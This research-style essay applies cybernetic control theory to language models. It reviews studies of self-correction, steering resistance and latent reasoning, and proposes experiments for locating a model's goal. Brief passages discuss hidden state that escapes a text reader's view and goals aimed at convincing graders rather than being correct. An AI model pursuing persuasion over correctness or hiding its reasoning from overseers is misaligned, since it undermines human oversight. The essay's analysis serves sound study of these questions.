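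In 1948, W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four linked units, each with a needle. When a needle strayed beyond set limits, its unit switched to random new settings until the needle stayed within them. The machine stored no plan for getting back within the limits. In the 1970s, William Powers described behaviour as the control of perception, in which an organism compares what it senses with an internal reference value and acts to reduce the difference. Higher-level loops can set the reference values of lower ones. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* credits the physiologist Walter Cannon with an earlier version of this idea of a movable target.

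These accounts require a target, a way to measure departures from it, and a correction that reduces them. A model that can tell a prefilled word isn't its own, as in the experiments by G. and Lindsey, has detected a departure but not reduced it.

A controller doesn't need memory to correct errors. A simple thermostat does it by acting only on the present reading. A system can also have memory without correcting errors, like a tape recorder that stores hours of sound. So we can't tell whether a model has a goal just from whether it has hidden state.

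### What memory adds

Memory can still make a controller more accurate. Suppose the target is 20 °C, it is −5 °C outside, and the heating raises the room's temperature by an amount called the control:

output = control + disturbance

Here the output is the room's temperature and the disturbance is −5. One controller stores nothing and sets the control to four times the error:

control = 4 × (20 − output)

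Putting this into the first equation gives 5 × output = 75, so if the room responds gradually, it settles at 15 °C. The 5-degree error can't disappear, because it is what keeps the heating on.

A stronger reaction leaves a smaller error, so multiplying by 99 instead of 4 brings the room to 19.75 °C. But strong reactions to old readings overshoot. Even a factor of 4 turns a reading of 16 into 11, then 31, then −49 if the controller uses the previous step's reading, the room responds at once, and the system can cool as well as heat. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such growing swings to those of patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water while raising it to their mouths.

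Another controller stores the control value and adds half of each error to it:

new control = old control + 0.5 × (20 − output)

The control starts at 20 and the output at 15. Over the next three steps, the control rises to 22.5, 23.75 and 24.375, and the output to 17.5, 18.75 and 19.375. The error halves at every step, so the control approaches 25 and the output approaches 20. The stored value then keeps the heating on even though no error remains. If the outside temperature falls to −8 °C, the room drops to 17 °C and the same rule, which engineers call integral control, raises the control to 28, although the controller never measures the outside temperature.

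### Where a language model could keep the running total

Suppose a language model controls a room's heating through a tool. At each turn, the program reports the temperature and the model writes a new setting.

A transcript that contains the settings already contains the running total. The model looks up the last setting and the latest temperature, calculates half the error and adds it to that setting. These few operations fit into a fixed number of layers however long the run lasts, because each new total returns to the bottom layer as text.

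If the program removes the settings from the transcript but leaves the temperatures, the model can recompute the total. After readings of 15, 17.5 and 18.75, the errors add up to 8.75, so the control should be 20 + 0.5 × 8.75 = 24.375. Attention can average the errors in one layer, and later layers can multiply by the number of readings. The model couldn't keep updating a total in the cache with each reading, because each update would need at least one more layer, and a model with 26 layers would run out after at most 26 readings. Recomputing works here because the errors can be added in any order, but it might fail for a rule whose steps can't be combined.

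A model that feeds back a hidden vector could keep the total in that vector and update it at every step, without needing a written number or a rule with a shortcut. A reader of the text could then see the temperatures and the effects of the heating, but not the stored total that links them.

Feeding back a vector also skips a step that corrects small errors when the model writes a token. A hidden state that is slightly off usually still produces the same token, and looking up that token's embedding removes the error. Chang and colleagues describe this as projecting the hidden state onto the nearest embedding, in models that use the same table for input and output.

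In the heating example, a small error in the stored control wouldn't matter much. If the control drifts from 25 to 26, the room warms to 21 °C, and the next readings bring the control back down. But if a vector stores the order of shuffled cups and no later input reveals that order, nothing outside the model will expose an error.

### Memory that can't repair itself

Some kinds of memory can't remove such errors on their own. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved this for affine updates, which have the form

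new state = A × old state + b

where A and b may depend on the input but not on the old state. Linear attention and Mamba's state-space layers work this way.

Suppose a model represents a lamp as 1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. Pressing the switch twice leaves the lamp as it was, so the combined update must return 1 to 1 and −1 to −1. An update of the form Ah + b, where h is the old state, does this only if A = 1 and b = 0, so a state that has drifted to 1.2 stays at 1.2. A nonlinear update such as (3h − h³)/2 also preserves 1 and −1, but applying it repeatedly moves 1.2 back toward 1, first to about 0.94 and then to about 0.99.

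The researchers trained 13 types of recurrent model on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The two types whose updates depended on the old state remained at least 90% accurate at 1,000 steps on all three tasks. Most of the affine models failed earlier. When tracking the order of three objects, for example, a two-layer Gated DeltaNet lasted only 200 steps. One affine model reached 1,000 on that task, because small errors can take a long time to build up.

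Chung and colleagues also added noise to the hidden states and compared each run with one without added noise. In some affine models the noise faded, but only because everything in their state faded. The other two types of model removed the noise selectively. Fading noise is therefore not always a sign of error correction.

### Recovery in written reasoning

For a language model, the departure has to be measured on the task, because the distance between two texts or two hidden states doesn't measure how wrong an answer is. Pakniyat defines the departure as the distance between each checkable claim and the right value. If each claim has at least a 2% chance of being wrong when all earlier claims are right, the chance that 100 claims are all correct is at most 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The final answer can still be right more often than that if later claims correct earlier ones. Pakniyat stresses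 that the architecture alone doesn't determine whether errors grow or shrink.

Reasoning models often recover from errors in their written work. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, cut off correct reasoning by nine open models at five different points, inserted a false fact, a wrong step, random characters or some other disturbance, and had the model continue eight times. On 600 mathematics problems that every model could solve undisturbed, most models still reached the right answer in the majority of continuations for nearly every problem. The strongest models remained more than 99% accurate after up to five wrong steps in the same solution.

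Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. When the researchers inserted an encyclopedia passage about slavery into a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote that the passage was unrelated to its problem and returned to the number. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. The share rose after most disturbances and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery also lengthened the reasoning, by 53% to 665% after an irrelevant passage, depending on the model.

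One test suggests that a model can recover without the activations cached during the earlier reasoning. The researchers had QwQ-32B, a strong model, continue disturbed reasoning that a model with 1.5 billion weights had started. QwQ-32B had only the text and its own weights to work from, and it recovered on 97.1% of problems, compared with 99.3% when it had started the reasoning itself. The small model recovered on 67.1% of problems when continuing QwQ-32B's reasoning, about the same as with its own. A model may still use its cached activations when it continues its own reasoning.

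### Blind spots and imitation

Models without reasoning training leave many more errors uncorrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message and compared how often the model reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − accuracy with error in own turn / accuracy with error in user's message

Across 14 open models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. These models could correct many of the errors but often didn't do so in their own turn. Tsui chose the errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often models miss their natural mistakes. When Tsui showed models errors from their own earlier answers as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

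Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in five common fine-tuning datasets contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the median examples in two large reasoning datasets contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, even on mathematics, although over 98% of the examples came from other subjects. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

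These results support another interpretation, that the model is continuing text in which people correct themselves rather than pursuing a correct answer. Such text usually contains a correction after "Wait" but usually not after a polished solution. Consistent with this, when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content, expressions of doubt fell to about half their usual rate, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change.

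The rival reading, that models imitate human corrections, explains how they acquired the behaviour but doesn't rule out feedback. To continue a careful person's text after "17 × 24 = 400", a model has to detect the error and produce 408, which is feedback even if the model learned to do it by imitation. The two readings lead to different predictions only if the imitation is superficial, with the model writing "Wait" where people tend to write it, whether or not there is an error.

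The evidence that the loop corrects errors is mixed. Expressions of doubt increased most after false or irrelevant insertions, but they also increased slightly after a correct step written by another model. In one case, the model wrote "Wait" and then agreed with the step. Both errors and unfamiliar text therefore prompt expressions of doubt.

### Pushing the activations off course

Changing the text can't show whether a model also corrects errors in its internal activity. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics, and added an unrelated concept to the models' hidden states at every generated token. When they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions during a question about probability, it began writing about standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!"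 and explained probability, although the steering continued. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Without the push, no model restarted in any of 7,892 responses, so the restarts depended on something going wrong. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised its share of successful recoveries to 14.8%.

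To find out what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic text into a fresh run without the push. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2% to 3% under the push. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under the push. The model could therefore detect that it had gone off topic from the text alone, and the disturbed activations made it worse at both detecting and correcting the error.

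A second control concerned the text after a restart. With the push still on, the model's text scored 8.7 when it started from nothing and 30.4 when it continued a passage on the right topic. Text after the model's own corrections scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that on-topic words explain only about half of the recovery. But the 54.5 comes only from runs known to have recovered, which would raise the score even if no hidden process resisted the push. The words of the correction may also be a stronger cue than an ordinary passage on the topic.

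Twenty-six internal features also responded differently to on-topic and off-topic text. Switching them off reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce them. These features help produce the correction, but they may do so by responding to the words already generated. In a separate test, training a smaller Llama model on invented self-corrections made it restart more often but did not make each restart more successful.

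In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that models fall into false answers easily and have difficulty recovering from them. Akarlar tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on prompts to which it sometimes gave a true answer and sometimes a false one. Replacing one hidden state in a true run with one from a false run made the answer false in up to 87.5% of 24 trials. The reverse replacement made it true in at most 33.3%. But when the model answered these prompts again without any replacement, its answer was true only 10.4% of the time, so the imbalance may mostly reflect how common false answers already were.

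### Errors in the cache and in fed-back vectors

A model that recovers easily from a wrong sentence can fail almost completely when its cache is damaged. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) added noise to the cached entries for the first of a model's 28 layers, which reduced its score from 0.665 to 0.030, even though the entries for the other 27 layers were exactly right. Ordinary generation doesn't recompute cached entries, so it couldn't repair the damaged ones. Coherent changes can be less destructive. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, replaced part of the cached history with entries from another topic. This changed the topic of the output in 64 of 324 settings, though some of these runs later partly returned to the original topic.

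*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) calls the usual design for continuous thoughts "open-loop" because later steps use a thought without checking whether it still fits the question. Similarly, *Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (2026) says that Coconut's update has no mechanism for correcting errors. Coconut has no built-in checker, but every pass can attend to the question, so training could in principle teach the network to compare a thought with the question.

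Experiments have so far found little sign that the loop corrects errors. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one continuous thought to zero. This changed 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic answers in several models, but mostly under 10% of answers to common-sense questions. An unchanged answer might mean that later thoughts corrected the error, or that the answer never depended on the zeroed thought.

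Chang and colleagues report that a measure they call energy falls steadily from one thought to the next, and describe this as a descent towards the answer. But they trained the measure to fall along the sequence, so it could be tracking only the number of thoughts so far. A better test would be to disturb a thought and check whether the next ones return to the same path.

Two studies of looped models come closer to testing error correction. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that after their first wrong intermediate result, the models sometimes returned to the right path but rarely stayed on it. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that under heavy noise, models that reread the input on every pass stayed fairly close to their output without noise, while models that only carried a hidden state forward did not. This fits the cybernetic account, because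 the input gives each pass something fixed to compare its state with.

### Measurements from outside

A model checking its own answer has to use the same knowledge that may have produced the error. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), earlier studies found that models generally couldn't correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Most of these studies predate reasoning models, which do much better. *Cross-Context Review* proposes having a model review its work in a fresh session, where the work no longer appears as its own output.

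A tool can supply a measurement that the model couldn't produce alone. Suppose a coding agent runs a program's tests and three fail. It edits the code and reruns the tests, and one fails. After another edit, all of them pass. The number of failures measures how far the program is from passing every test, and the edits reduce that number. The loop runs through the model, the files and the test program, and each result enters the model as text.

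This boundary explains a disagreement about terms. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) models ordinary generation as a closed loop because each token affects the next step. Pakniyat calls the same process open-loop because it has no outside input, and leaves how tool results affect the task error to future work.

An agent that fixes its code after seeing test results might have fixed it without them, just by trying again. To test this, experimenters could give some runs the real results, some no results and some the results of a different program. If the results guide the corrections, the real ones should help most, and results from the wrong program should lead the agent to change code that already works.

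### Telling the channels apart

The heating example offers a cleaner experiment, because an experimenter can calculate what a correcting system should do. The model learns the target, receives a temperature after each setting and never learns that it is −5 °C outside. Once the room has settled at 20 °C with a setting of 25, the experimenter changes one channel at a time:

| Channel | Change | Result that would point to this channel |
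|---|---|---|
| Text | Change the last written setting from 25 to 15 and recompute the cache | The next setting is near 15. If the model works from the temperatures instead, it stays near 25 |
| Cache | Keep the text, but transplant entries for words shared with a run that needs a setting of 28 | The next setting moves towards 28, and returns to 25 if the program recomputes the cache first |
| Fed-back vector | Keep the text and cache, but insert the vector from the run that needs 28 | The next setting moves towards 28 |

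These results would show only where the control value is stored. To test for correction, the experimenter lets the run continue and measures the distance from 20 °C at each step. If the distance shrinks, the experimenter can recompute the cache or block the fed-back vector at each step to see whether the correction depends on it. A transplant from a run with the same setting should have no effect, and a random change of the same size shows how much of the response comes from disruption alone.

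Measurements of error correction should cover several steps. In an experiment on repetitive text, *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) changed a model's hidden state and found that the model's behaviour correlated at 0.842 with a later change in one hidden quantity, but at only 0.199 with the immediate change.

Two further changes help distinguish error correction from the alternatives. If the program keeps reporting 15 °C whatever the model does, integral control raises the setting by 2.5 at every step, while a model that only writes a plausible story about a room warming up would let its settings level off. If the prompt changes the target to 22 °C, a correcting system should settle there and oppose disturbances in both directions, while a system whose disturbances merely fade would return to the same default as before.

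### Where the goal would be

If changing the target temperature in the prompt from 20 to 22 changes the temperature the room settles at, the target is specific to that run. The target is in the text if editing the words and recomputing the cache changes it. It is also in the cache if transplanting cached activations from another run changes it while the text stays the same.

If fresh runs counteract the same deviations without being told to, the target they steer toward is stored in the weights. Corrections of false arithmetic come close to this, because the problem specifies what to calculate but the rules of arithmetic come from training. A preference that returns across many unrelated prompts would be a clearer case.

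If an error shrinks only when a tool reports it, the system that corrects it includes the tool. In the coding example, changing the tests could change the resulting program, whereas swapping in another competent model might not. The target would then be in the test suite, much as a heating system's target is set on the thermostat's dial, which is separate from the boiler. There is no reason to expect all of an agent's goal to be inside the model.

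### What the goal is about

Theorists who define goals by a system's history can accept all these tests and still object that present feedback doesn't determine the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues define the error as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", which leaves someone else to decide which state is the purpose. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C also keeps its internal metal strip at a constant curvature. The feedback alone doesn't determine which of these is the goal.

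Powers proposed separately disturbing each variable that the loop might control. If someone holds a match near the sensor in a cold room, the thermostat turns the heating off, so the loop controls the sensor's temperature, not the room's. Similarly, experimenters could give a model problems where the correct answer differs from the answer that looks most convincing, and see which one its corrections move toward.

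A history-based theorist would reply that the match made the thermostat malfunction. The cold room counts as a failure only because the thermostat's designers installed it to heat the room. Likewise, if a language model's training rewarded correct answers, corrections that lead to a convincing falsehood are errors, even when the present loop reaches that falsehood smoothly.

But history can leave the goal's content open too. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and natural selection favoured this because most of them were flies. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's target is flies or small dark things, since its ancestors were rewarded for catching things that were both. Training that rewarded answers both correct and convincing to the grader leaves the same ambiguity about whether the goal is to be correct or to convince. History also can't show whether a goal that training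 once favoured is still active in a given run. An experimenter can find that out only by disturbing the run and seeing which changes it corrects.
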